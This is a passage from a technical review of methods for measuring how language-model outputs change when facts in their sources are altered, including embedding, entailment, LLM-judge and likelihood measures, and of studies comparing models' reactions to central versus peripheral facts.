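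FOF-Bench probably exaggerates the problem. The restyled versions averaged 574 words, against 116 for the originals and the altered copies, so the large difference in length, as well as the change in style, made F2LLM's task harder. Nobody checked by hand that the restyled versions kept every fact. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) separated wording from meaning more carefully, using nine configurations of embedding models. When the reversed instructions shared most of their words with the original and the faithful paraphrases shared few, most tests put every reversal closer to the original than any paraphrase. When Frias matched the amount of shared wording, the two best configurations put the reversal further from the original than the paraphrase in 79 to 90 per cent of pairings, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

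Embeddings therefore do contain some information about whether a verdict has changed, although Frias had only ten original sentences for each task. But differences in wording usually obscure that information, and a researcher can't match the wording of outputs that a model writes freely. Frias also audited a working safety check meant to flag rewritten instructions that drifted from the original. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" left the similarity at 0.96, well above the alarm threshold of 0.60.

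### Entailment

An embedding model processes each text separately. *Computation Over Geometry* (2026) reports that models can identify a shared meaning in similarly worded sentences more reliably when they process both sentences together. An entailment model processes two texts together and estimates the probability that the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Two texts mean the same if each follows from the other, so the researcher runs the model in both directions and uses the lower of the two entailment probabilities, or their average, as the similarity.

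This catches the reversed verdict in Aldermere, since "build the wall" and "do not build the wall" contradict each other, but it handles extra detail badly. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) paired the shortest and longest correct answers to each of 1,000 questions. One answer might be "Charles Darwin", and the other might add the title and date of his book. The average entailment score was only 0.29, because the longer answer doesn't follow from the shorter one. An ordinary embedding model had the opposite problem. On a different set of pairs, it gave an average similarity of 0.91 to contradictory answers, such as one naming Darwin and one naming Alfred Wallace as the author of *The Origin of Species*.

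*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) illustrates the same problem using a question about the capital of Australia. Several answers correctly named Canberra but added different invented details, and the entailment model treated them as almost complete disagreement. The solution was to extract the short answer from each text and compare those instead.

Two pages of advice are harder to reduce in this way and will nearly always differ in some detail. In *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026), an entailment model classed 86 to 90 per cent of open-ended answers as neither following from nor contradicting a reference summary, while the cosine similarity of the same texts was above 99 per cent. Either measure may therefore give the same result for almost all long outputs.

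Comparing sentence by sentence helps, but it doesn't remove the sensitivity to wording, as Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) found in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*. They rewrote summaries without changing the facts, and scores from entailment-based methods still changed, especially when the rewrite shortened the summary or expressed a statement as an equivalent negation.

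### A language model as judge

The researcher can also ask another language model to judge how similar the two outputs are in meaning. The judge can consider context and, in principle, ignore differences in style.

*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) compared several methods on a related task, detecting false answers that ChatGPT had written from source documents. When the threshold was set to catch about 95 per cent of the false answers, an embedding method also flagged every correct one, and a combination of entailment models flagged 57 per cent of the correct ones. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, flagged only 7 per cent of the correct answers but caught only 67 per cent of the false ones. Sinha estimated that an embedding method with the same catch rate as the judge would still flag about 78 per cent of the correct answers, so the judge's lower catch rate explains only part of its advantage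 over the embedding method.

The scores themselves are harder to interpret. Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, altered one sentence in passages from Wikipedia and had seven models rate the similarity of the two versions from 0 to 100. Every model rated inserting "not" as a bigger change than swapping a name, and swapping a name as a bigger change than swapping "and" with "or". But the average score for a single sentence and its negation ranged from 18 with GPT-4o and Gemma 4 to 52 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

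This problem is worse in longer documents. When one sentence was negated in a document of 15 to 19 sentences, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 99 per cent of pairs a similarity score of 90 or above, while GPT-4o scored 16 per cent of pairs that high. If GPT-5.6 Sol were the judge in the Aldermere test, and the prompt asked only for overall similarity, it could easily give a high score despite the reversed verdict, because the other sentences are unchanged.

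The judge's prompt also affects the scores. Aksoy and colleagues' original prompt described what scores in each quarter of the scale mean. Removing these descriptions raised Gemma's average score for negated passages from 81 to 91, and substituting a stricter rubric based on equivalence lowered it to 64. A researcher therefore needs to use the same judge and prompt throughout, and can't compare a shift of 0.2 in one study with a shift of 0.2 in another.

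### One pair of sentences, three measures

The sentences "The insurer must pay" and "The insurer may pay" share almost all their words, so their embeddings will be close. An entailment model should find that the inference works in only one direction, because a duty to pay implies permission to pay but not the reverse. A judge has to decide how serious the difference is.

Baral (2026), in *LexFlip*, ran all three measures on 373 edits of this kind to French-language statutes from Quebec, many of which swapped *doit* (must) and *peut* (may). Since the measures have different scales, Baral calculated how far each edit moved the score from that of an identical sentence towards that of an unrelated one:

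$$\text{share of range} = \frac{\text{identical} - \text{edited}}{\text{identical} - \text{unrelated}}$$

The figures below are averages over all the edits.

| Measure | Identical sentence | Edited sentence | Unrelated sentence | Share of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity (LaBSE) | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.292 | 0.04 |
| Language model as judge (DeepSeek) | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.37 |
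| Entailment in both directions | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.67 |

Turning a duty into an option produces almost no change in meaning on the embedding measure, but on the entailment measure the change is two-thirds as large as replacing the sentence with an unrelated one.

Entailment's lead may be partly due to the choice of edits, since negations and swaps between words like "must" and "may" are common in the data used to train entailment models. The judge's result depended heavily on its instructions, which were to deduct one point for each legal error. In a separate comparison of prompts, its share was 0.42 with such instructions and 0.69 with simpler ones. The judge also gave an average of 4.7 out of 10 when "must" became "may", but 8.0 when "may" became "must". A distance should be the same in both directions, so researchers who use a judge should present each pair in both orders and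 average the scores.

### Comparison claim by claim

For longer outputs, the researcher can split each text into separate claims and count how many they share. If $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of claims, one simple distance is

$$d = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Comparing the two lists lets her see what changed. If the new advice no longer mentions the 40 flooded houses, that claim appears only in the list from the old advice.

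A language model can split the text into claims, as it can for the facts in the file. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), a manual check of 410 claims found one that misstated the original text and 13 that were unclear without it. *VetScore* (2026) reports problems, mostly minor, in 11 of 120 passages.

Matching the claims is harder. Aksoy and colleagues had Gemma reduce each document to statements with a subject, a relation and an object, and then counted exact matches. Identical documents scored only 58 out of 100 on average, because Gemma phrased the statements differently each time. In one run a subject was "the half-built sloop", and in another it was "Stork", the ship's name. This variation meant that an altered document scored higher than an identical one in 37 to 41 per cent of comparisons. An entailment model or a judge can match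 claims more flexibly, but this brings back some of their own errors.

Counting claims also gives every claim the same weight. If two versions of the Aldermere advice contain 40 claims each and differ only in the recommendation, they share 39 of 41 distinct claims, so the distance is 0.05. The researcher should decide in advance which claims matter most, such as the recommendation, the height of the wall and the main reason, and report those separately.

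### Likelihood of a fixed output

The measures so far compare two outputs. Another approach, like leave-one-out attribution, keeps one output fixed and asks how much less likely it becomes when the source changes, but it contradicts a fact instead of deleting one. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, used this to detect omissions in summaries of meetings. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the text before it. For a summary $S$ of $T$ tokens and a source $X$, the average log-probability is

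$$\ell(S \mid X) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(s_t \mid X, s_{<t})$$

The researchers calculated this with the original source and again with a corrupted one, and measured how far it dropped.

One source reported that nearly three quarters of primary schools were doing well. The full summary repeated this figure, while an edited copy said only "a large share". Changing the source to "two thirds" should make the full summary less likely but affect the vaguer copy less. Karkehabadi and colleagues built 80 such pairs and scored them with four open models.

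In random pairings of a full summary with an edited one, the drop was larger for the full summary 71 to 78 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Averaging over up to three corruptions of the same fact raised this to 76 to 83 per cent. The best method that only compared texts, an entailment model, reached 64 per cent.

Three controls tested what lay behind these figures:

- Shuffling. When the researchers paired each example with a corruption intended for another, the result fell to between 53 and 55 per cent, close to guessing. The signal therefore depended on changing the right fact.
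- Deletion. Removing the target fact worked about as well as contradicting it, at 73 to 79 per cent. Removing an unrelated passage gave 49 to 53 per cent.
- Paraphrase. The researchers reworded the fact without changing its meaning and subtracted the resulting drop from the drop after a corruption. This left only 59 to 62 per cent.

The paraphrase result is the most damaging because it implies that much of the measured effect came from wording. A summary that repeats the words "three quarters" probably becomes less likely when a paraphrase removes those words from the source, even if the meaning stays the same. The set of examples was also small, and 12 of the 80 pairs had construction errors, though excluding them made little difference.

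For Aldermere, the method would keep the original advice and measure how much its likelihood fell after each corruption. The same text and source always give the same score, so random variation between outputs doesn't interfere, and the method can detect changes too small to alter what the model writes. But like leave-one-out scores, it doesn't show what the model would write instead, and many commercial services don't provide the necessary probabilities.

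Averaging over tokens also dilutes the measured change when the output is long. Suppose the new river level cuts the probability of one crucial token from 0.9 to 0.01 and doesn't affect the others. The log-probability of that token falls by 4.5. The average drop per token is 0.9 for a five-token answer but only 0.0045 for a 1,000-token answer.

### Short answers and open-ended text

If the council asks a yes-or-no question, the researcher can simply count how often the answer changes. Where she has access to the answer probabilities, she should compare those as well. Yang and colleagues point out that a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85 is a real change, even though the most likely answer is still "yes". They recommend measures such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the two sets of probabilities $P$ and $Q$ with their average $M$:

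$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k \log_2 \frac{P_k}{M_k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k \log_2 \frac{Q_k}{M_k}$$

The measure runs from 0 to 1 and is about 0.02 in this example. In their simulations, it detected moderate effects that a count of changed answers mostly missed.

For short answers in the model's own words, such as a name or a quantity, checking whether each answer entails the other works well once the researcher has extracted the answers from any surrounding text. A promising alternative is an embedding model trained for the task. Hoche and colleagues trained one on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, having it process the question along with each answer. The average similarity of contradictory answers fell from 0.91 to 0.45, and short and long versions of the same answer scored 0.80.

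For open-ended text, the best measure is a judge's answer to a narrow question. "Do these two reports give the council the same recommendation?" is better than "How similar are these reports?", because unchanged sentences can make two reports seem similar even when their recommendations differ. The prompt should also include an instruction to ignore whether the advice is true, since judges can mark down text that faithfully follows a false source. A claim-by-claim comparison can then show whether the reasons changed too.

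Before relying on any of these measures, a researcher should test it on a few outputs whose relationship she already knows: the same advice twice, the same advice reworded, and the same advice with the verdict reversed. If the measure places the reworded version further from the original than the reversed one, she needs a different measure.

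## Do models react more to central facts than to peripheral ones?

Most models react more to central facts than to peripheral ones when the central fact is the answer to the question. When a model has to infer which facts matter, the difference is smaller, and some models react as strongly to irrelevant facts as to relevant ones.

None of the closest experiments runs the full test, which is to contradict central and peripheral facts in the same way in a file like Aldermere's and compare both effects with a noise floor. Some add or delete facts instead of contradicting them. Others edit only central facts or only peripheral ones.

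### When a document states the answer

The largest differences come from exam questions. In *RAGSTRESS*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) gave five models 700 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, along with short reference articles. Another model, Claude 3 Haiku, had written the articles from the exam, so the article on each question stated the correct answer.

The researchers then had Claude 3 Haiku damage the articles in several ways. One edit replaced the correct answer with a wrong one. Another kept the correct answer but added a statement that a different answer was correct. A third kept the correct answer and added two or three off-topic sentences. The table shows the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly.

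| Model | No articles | Undamaged articles | Off-topic text added | Rival answer added | Answer replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 89.2 | 74.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 99.4 | 98.2 | 51.0 | 52.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1 | 99.9 | 98.9 | 65.0 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 42.1 | 29.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 98.6 | 94.0 | 31.7 | 27.2 |

Replacing the answer lowered accuracy by 25 to 69 points more than adding off-topic text did, but one edit replaces text and the other adds it. A fairer comparison is between adding a rival answer and adding off-topic text. The rival answer lowered accuracy by 10 to 62 points more, so the models were reacting to what the new sentences meant and not just to their presence.

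The study therefore has both a central and a peripheral arm, but only in a loose sense, because it never contradicts a peripheral fact. The closest it comes is a fourth edit, which put a typing error into a number in the correct answer (100 might become 1000) but didn't change the answer's letter. This lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 10 points. The wrong number isn't entirely peripheral, since it could reasonably make a reader doubt the answer. Many exam answers also contain no number, which probably kept the average effect small.

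Yang, Ma and Du treat a fall in accuracy as harm, which it is for someone who wants correct answers, but it is also a sign that models use the evidence they are given. Qwen3-32B answered 83 per cent of the questions correctly without any articles, but only 30 per cent when the articles were wrong, so it must often have followed an article on questions it could answer correctly without one.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest gap, but it didn't ignore the articles. With unaltered articles it answered almost everything correctly, 21 points better than with no articles. With false articles it scored about the same as with none. It probably accepted the articles where it had no firm answer of its own and rejected many that contradicted what it had learned in training. A small central shift can therefore mean that a model read the false statement and rejected it. This problem arises only with public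 knowledge, so it wouldn't affect a test on Aldermere's file.

Irrelevant text matters more when a question requires several documents. *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?* (2026) examines questions that a retrieval system had answered wrongly, such as where the composer of a certain film died. The experiment compared each repair with a sham edit matched for length and position. Relative to the sham edits, adding the missing evidence had an effect of 0.223 on correct answers, and deleting passages that didn't support the answer had an effect of 0.101. Adding evidence therefore had about twice the effect of deleting irrelevant passages, although the two figures come from overlapping but different sets of failures. Because the experiment included only questions the system had failed, the second figure also doesn't show how often irrelevant passages cause errors in general.

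### When the model has to work out what matters

DERELAB, the benchmark of logic problems with made-up words, is a harder test because no sentence states the answer. In one type of problem, things inherit properties from the larger groups they belong to. For example, suppose tools are made of titanium, Kitylus and Atools are two kinds of tool, and the question is whether one variety of Kitylu is made of titanium. Adding the fact that Kitylus are not made of titanium changes the answer, but adding the same fact about Atools should not, even though the two statements are worded almost identically.

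This similarity in form makes DERELAB the closest of these experiments to the full test. Sadhu and colleagues used 300 conversations of this type, half easy and half hard, and compared models on two measures. The first is the average change in the model's confidence after relevant updates divided by the average change after irrelevant ones. The second is the percentage of irrelevant updates after which the model switched to a wrong answer.

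| Model | Ratio, easy | Ratio, hard | Wrong switches, easy | Wrong switches, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.29 | 1.33 | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.19 | 1.07 | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, extended reasoning | 0.94 | 1.01 | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.03 | 0.99 | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B (mixture of experts) | 0.85 | 0.89 | 1.5% | 3.3% |
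| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.98 | 1.00 | 4.2% | 5.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 15.2% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.68 | 0.82 | 36.2% | 31.9% |

Sadhu and colleagues conclude that only GPT-5.1 and the ordinary version of Qwen3-32B consistently distinguish relevant evidence from irrelevant evidence. The ratio is weak support for this because it measures changes in the probability that the model gives to whichever answer is correct at the time. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 1, and a new fact then makes "no" correct. If the model switches fully to "no", the measured change is zero, because the correct answer had a probability of 1 both before and after the update. If the model stays certain of "yes", the probability of the correct answer drops from 1 to 0, the largest change possible.

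A ratio above 1 can therefore come from a failure to revise, and a nearly perfect model can score below 1. The extended-reasoning version of Qwen3-32B answered correctly after 99.8 per cent of the easy irrelevant updates, but its ratio was 0.94. The measure also compares each answer with the first one in the conversation rather than the one just before the update, so the effect of an earlier relevant fact can look like a reaction to a later irrelevant one.

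Switches to a wrong answer are easier to interpret, and ranking the models by them gives a different order. Most models almost never switched to a wrong answer after an irrelevant update. Llama 3.1 8B did so after about one in three irrelevant updates, and the much larger Llama model after about one in seven of the easy ones. Gemma 4 E4B rarely switched, but that makes it look better than it is. It was right only 45 per cent of the time after easy irrelevant updates, and it mostly kept the wrong answers it already had.

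The clearest figures on central facts come from another type of problem in the same benchmark, which uses rules with exceptions ("red objects are generally cubic"). GPT-5.1 has the highest ratio in the table, but when a new fact defeated a conclusion it had accepted, it correctly changed its answer in only 3.5 per cent of cases. On the easy inheritance problems it answered 96.6 per cent of all questions correctly, so its performance depended heavily on the type of problem.

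Models sometimes correctly classified a new fact as weakening a conclusion but still did not revise the conclusion. After each update to the rule problems, the researchers asked whether the new fact strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect. GPT-5-mini correctly chose "weakened" for 95.4 per cent of the defeating facts, but corrected its conclusion after only 20.3 per cent of them. Judging the model by its conclusions alone would therefore understate how often it could identify a defeating fact.

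Without extended reasoning, Qwen3-32B was 67 points more accurate on facts that confirmed its belief than on facts that defeated it. Extended reasoning reduced this gap to 1 point. For some models, the gap also depended on the order of the two questions. The Gemma mixture-of-experts model had no gap when it gave its conclusion first, but a 26-point gap when it first had to name the effect of the new fact.

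A central fact may also have less effect if it is several steps from the conclusion. In five of the nine configurations in the table, the model's confidence in the correct answer fell as the number of steps grew. Gemma 4 31B's confidence fell by about 6 percentage points per step, although the model was among the best at ignoring irrelevant updates.

### Law and medicine

Legal cases have a similar structure, because the law determines which facts matter. Whether a defendant injured someone by accident or on purpose may change which statute applies, but the defendant's education shouldn't. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, built a test from criminal cases, with some edits that should change the applicable statutes and others that should not.

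GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 for changing its choice of statutes when the facts required it. When the right choice stayed the same, it kept its original set of statutes in only 6 per cent of cases. This shows that GPT-5.2 is easy to mislead about the law, but not that it reacts more to ordinary peripheral facts than to central ones. The edits that left the right choice unchanged were attacks meant to mislead the model, such as irrelevant statutes, invented legal authorities or instructions to reach a certain verdict. The score also requires the whole set of statutes to stay the same, and without a figure for plain reruns, we can't tell how often the set would have changed anyway.

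The same researchers tried to make the model more selective by having a separate program check the extracted facts against formal versions of the statutes. This raised the score for necessary changes to 0.84, and the system kept its original choice under attack in 26 per cent of cases. The gains on both measures suggest that a model can become more responsive to central facts without becoming more responsive to everything.

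Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) matched their edits more carefully in a medical experiment, *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* They gave nine models case reports one observation at a time and let them either wait for more or commit to a diagnosis. In 318 cases, they inserted an observation that pointed to a wrong diagnosis. It came in a strong and a weak version, with the same type of evidence, format and position in the case. The strong version lowered accuracy by up to 26.7 points more than the weak one. The models therefore responded to how much the evidence supported a diagnosis, not only to the presence of new information.

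The models also reacted to additions with no diagnostic value. The researchers inserted either a repetition of an earlier observation or a piece of clinically irrelevant text, then compared the model's next response with and without the addition. The responses differed in 5.5 to 34.4 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model. Some of this is probably ordinary variation between runs, but at the upper end of the range, the effect of a minor central fact would be hard to detect.

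Reordering the observations, without changing any of them, altered 29 to 53 per cent of the final outcomes. Order may seem peripheral, but it affected which evidence the models used, because most of them often committed to a diagnosis before they had seen enough. When a model waited until the evidence was sufficient, the order barely affected the probabilities it gave to the ten possible diagnoses.

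### When someone deletes the evidence

Three further studies delete evidence, and one of them also contradicts it. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, had two small models judge 190 claims in each of four languages. The evidence for each claim was a professional fact-checker's article, without the sentences that gave away the verdict. Shah then damaged the articles in four ways:

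- deleting sentences at random
- deleting the sentences most similar to the claim
- altering important details in the sentences most similar to the claim
- replacing sentences with random ones in the same language.

Each edit had a milder version, which affected 40 per cent of the sentences concerned, and a more severe one, which affected 70 per cent. Most of the claims were false, and the score is the percentage of false claims that the model labelled "Refuted".

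With intact English evidence, Llama 3.1 8B scored 80 per cent. In the milder condition, deleting the most similar sentences reduced this to 56 per cent, and altering them reduced it to 22 per cent. Contradicting the evidence lowered the score more than twice as much as removing it. The study has no matching comparison for peripheral facts, because Shah never altered details in the less relevant sentences.

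Deletion does have both a central arm (targeted deletion) and a peripheral arm (random deletion), and according to Shah, targeted deletion was generally more harmful. The difference may be modest. Llama lost 24 points in English under mild targeted deletion and 21 points in German under mild random deletion, though comparing across languages is rough. Random deletion is also a poor peripheral arm because it removes some important sentences too. Similarity to the claim is an imperfect guide to relevance, as it was for the old newspaper poll in Aldermere's file.

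In German, replacing sentences with random ones lowered Llama's score by only 4 points, even though this removed the original sentences just as deletion did. That is hard to explain if the models simply relied on whatever information was left. Perhaps Llama was more likely to refute a claim when the evidence looked complete. If so, deletion had some of its effect because it made the article shorter.

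The score can also mark a model wrong for using the evidence well. If the decisive sentence is missing, "Not Enough Evidence" is a better answer than "Refuted". The study used two other models to grade the reasoning, and their grades fell much less than accuracy did. For Llama's English answers, one judge's average fell from 19 to 15.5 out of 25 under the severe alterations, while accuracy fell from 80 to 17 per cent. Shah suspects that the judges missed flaws in the reasoning. But the judges were asked to assess how well the model used the evidence it was given, and a model that reasons sensibly from altered evidence deserves a fairly good grade.

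The language of the claims limited these results. Even with intact evidence, Llama refuted only 25 per cent of the false Greek claims, compared with 64 per cent after the claims were machine-translated into English. A model that has trouble processing a request is unlikely to show a large central shift.

Deletion is more natural in forecasting, because a forecaster normally works from several news articles of unequal value. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict events. They removed one article at a time from the prompts for 354 questions and averaged the forecast over three runs of each version of the prompt. Removing an article moved the probability by more than 5 percentage points in 460 of 1,303 cases.

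This can't show whether the model reacts more to relevant articles, because nobody rated the articles for relevance beforehand. It shows only that some articles affected the forecast and others didn't. Some of the 460 shifts may also be chance, since three runs give only a rough average. Better evidence comes from questions where an article in the prompt contained the correct answer. The model got 86 to 94 per cent of these right, compared with 26 to 33 per cent when no article contained the answer. Questions whose answers are already in the news may be easier for other reasons, but a gap that large suggests that the model can find a central fact among several articles.

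The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the model's written reasoning showed that an article had influenced its forecast. In 107 of the 460 cases (23 per cent), the forecast moved but the reasoning changed no more than it did between ordinary reruns. They measured changes in the reasoning by comparing words and characters, so they could have missed a small but important change in the argument. A researcher who applied the Aldermere test to the reasoning alone could still miss a fact that affected the conclusion.

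When the researchers added a misleading article instead of deleting one, its influence was usually visible. On 81 per cent of 489 questions, the model moved towards the false article and cited it. On 15 per cent it mentioned the article but resisted it, and on only 2.5 per cent it followed the article without mentioning it. One likely reason for the contrast with deletion is that a model cannot mention an article it never received.

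### Facts that the model itself called important

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested facts that the models themselves had identified as central. Six models answered 150 medical exam questions and named the key clinical concepts behind each answer. The researchers then removed the explicit mentions of one concept at a time and asked again. Only 23.3 per cent of the removals changed the answer. They conclude that most of the concepts in the models' explanations were not the real reasons for their answers.

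That conclusion is too strong, because a medical exam question usually contains several clues to the same diagnosis. The experiment also has no peripheral arm, since the researchers never removed concepts that the models considered unimportant. But they reworded each question three times, intending to preserve its content, and ran the original ten times, which allows a rough comparison. The table shows how often the answer changed after each treatment. For the reruns, it gives the percentage of answers that differed from the model's usual one.

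| Model | Key concept removed | Question reworded | Original rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 33% | 14% | 8% |
| MedGemma 27B | 23% | 10% | 4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% | 8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% | 9% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 30% | 17% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 28% | 51% | 27% |

For DeepSeek-R1, MedGemma and GPT-4o-mini, removing a key concept changed the answer more often than rewording the question did. For the other three models, it changed the answer no more often than rewording did, and for OpenBioLLM far less often. The rerun column understates the noise, because two single runs can disagree with each other up to twice as often as a single run differs from the usual answer. OpenBioLLM's 28 per cent could therefore be entirely random variation.

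The study's worked example suggests the same thing. GPT-4o-mini named DiGeorge syndrome and an underactive parathyroid gland among its reasons for a diagnosis in a newborn. Neither appears in the printed case summary; the model inferred both from the baby's symptoms. Yet the study counts both as real causes of the answer, because the answer changed after they were "removed". If the full question didn't mention them either, there was nothing to remove, and the answer changed by chance.

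Noise would also explain what Bolla and colleagues call the correctness paradox. Removals changed 21 per cent of correct answers but 40 per cent of incorrect ones, and had less effect on questions that a model answered the same way every time. They take this to mean that correct and consistent answers often rest on shortcuts. A simpler explanation is that models are less certain when they are wrong, and an uncertain model changes its answer more often whatever happens to the question.

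### How much does the model matter, and how much the task?

Stronger models are better at ignoring peripheral facts. Llama 3.1 8B was the most affected by off-topic text in the exam articles and by irrelevant updates in the logic problems, while the updates rarely misled GPT-5.1 and the larger Gemma models. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), which changes only peripheral facts, uses 3,000 cases written for the test, in ten fields where decisions have serious consequences. GLM-5 changed its decision in 1.1 per cent of cases when the researchers swapped details such as a job applicant's name or university.

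Responses to central facts show no such steady improvement. Claude Opus 4.6 followed false exam answers less than the weaker models did, probably because it was better at judging when to trust an article. GPT-5.1 failed to revise its conclusions about rules with exceptions, even though the new facts were true and it had no reason to doubt them. Both models have small central shifts, but only GPT-5.1's reflects a mistake. Ranking models by relevance contrast would hide this difference.

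Researchers often don't know how much a model's answer should shift when a central fact changes. *LIBERTy* (2026) generates its texts from a known causal model, so the researchers can calculate how much each fact should matter. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, which had not been trained on the task, reacted less to changed facts than models that had, especially when the fact was a person's race, gender or age. The researchers think that developers trained the general models to discount these traits. If so, a small shift partly reflects the developers' deliberate choice about which facts should count.

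The task also affects how much models react to peripheral facts. Irrelevant facts have little effect when the options are short and clearly labelled. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) included an attribute irrelevant to the decision in one set of choices about drugs. Judging from the models' choices, that attribute was the most important one in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

Irrelevant details affect models more when they resemble relevant ones. The physics problems in *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) come with proofs that a certain detail can't affect the answer. These details still commonly changed the models' confidence, most of all when an irrelevant number nearly matched a relevant one. The size of the effect varied widely between models.

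Narratives are harder still, partly because people disagree about what is peripheral. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) had four models judge who was at fault in 2,939 accounts of personal conflicts. Superficial edits changed 7.5 per cent of verdicts, about the same as the 8.3 per cent that changed when the models were rerun on the unedited accounts. Telling the same story from another point of view changed 24.3 per cent. The researchers count this as a weakness because they consider the conflict unchanged. But someone who hears only one side of a quarrel has reason to consider whose side it is, so a model that does the same may be reading the story well.

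Most of these experiments used models that are several releases old. In the two studies closest to the full test, the newest models are GPT-5.1 and the Gemma 4 family for the logic problems, and Claude Opus 4.6 for the exam articles. Later models may well do better, particularly at ignoring irrelevant facts, where the best older models already made few errors. It is harder to predict whether they will also revise their conclusions more readily. Qwen3-32B improved greatly when it reasoned at length about the rules with exceptions, but in the medical study, extended reasoning made all seven models that Feng and colleagues tested this way more likely to commit to a diagnosis too early, in at least 94 per cent of cases.

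## Why do irrelevant facts change the output at all?

In DERELAB, irrelevant updates led Llama 3.1 8B to a wrong answer about a third of the time, and much stronger models also occasionally react to irrelevant text. Two causes are fairly well established. A model becomes more likely to use a word just because it appears in the context, and extra text can make the model less likely to give the answer it would otherwise have given. Both can happen without the model treating the irrelevant text as evidence, and both are easy to overlook because average accuracy often barely changes.

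### Flips that cancel out

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 21,000 characters of nonsense in front of benchmark questions. The nonsense was made of "pseudo-words", strings of three to eight random letters. Eight models answered up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. They answered each question 20 times without the nonsense and 20 times with it, across ten different nonsense texts.

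Average accuracy usually changed little. GPT-5.5's changed by less than one percentage point on every benchmark. Accuracy on individual questions changed more, rising on some and falling on others. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in 80 per cent of its runs and another in 20 per cent. With the nonsense added, the first falls to 30 per cent and the second rises to 70 per cent. The average stays at 50 per cent, although accuracy on each question changed by 50 percentage points.

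The table shows results for MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. "Average movement" is the average size of the change in a question's result, in either direction. The last column is the average fall among the tenth of questions with the largest falls. The researchers estimated the noise floor from the runs without nonsense and subtracted it from both of these columns.

| Model | Accuracy without nonsense | Change in accuracy | Average movement | Fall in the worst tenth |
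|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1 is the clearest case. Its chance of a correct answer fell by about 20 percentage points on the worst-affected questions, but gains on other questions offset this, so its overall accuracy didn't change.

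It is hard to predict which questions the nonsense will affect. The changes in one model did not correlate with the changes in another, so nobody can draw up a general list of fragile questions to avoid. A model's own uncertainty helps a little with prediction. Its results tended to change more on questions that it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong without the nonsense (a correlation of 0.21), but in no particular direction.

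Files rarely contain nonsense, so Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 with random web pages and with a history of other questions and answers from the same benchmark. All of these moved individual answers, and the history moved them most on average. The length of the added text also mattered, but even ten tokens of nonsense had some effect. Reasoning before answering reduced the movement. When GPT-4.1 worked step by step, its average movement on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points. A little reasoning also made GPT-5.4 much steadier, but its answers to some questions got much worse even at its highest reasoning setting.

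In the earlier test with exam articles, off-topic text lowered accuracy only slightly. The models had started at nearly 100 per cent, so few wrong answers could flip to right and cancel out flips in the other direction. The small fall is therefore probably close to the true number of flips. At 75 per cent accuracy, the same fall could hide many more flips. The semantic shift avoids this problem because a distance is never negative, so two answers that move in opposite directions both add to it.

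### Additions to a patient's case

The medical experiment by Feng and colleagues, in which models decide when to commit to a diagnosis, produced higher rates of change with more natural text. The researchers compared the next response after an insertion, and also ran whole cases to the end with and without an addition that contained nothing new: a repeated observation, a paraphrase of one, or irrelevant text. The final outcome changed in 8.3 to 31.7 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the addition.

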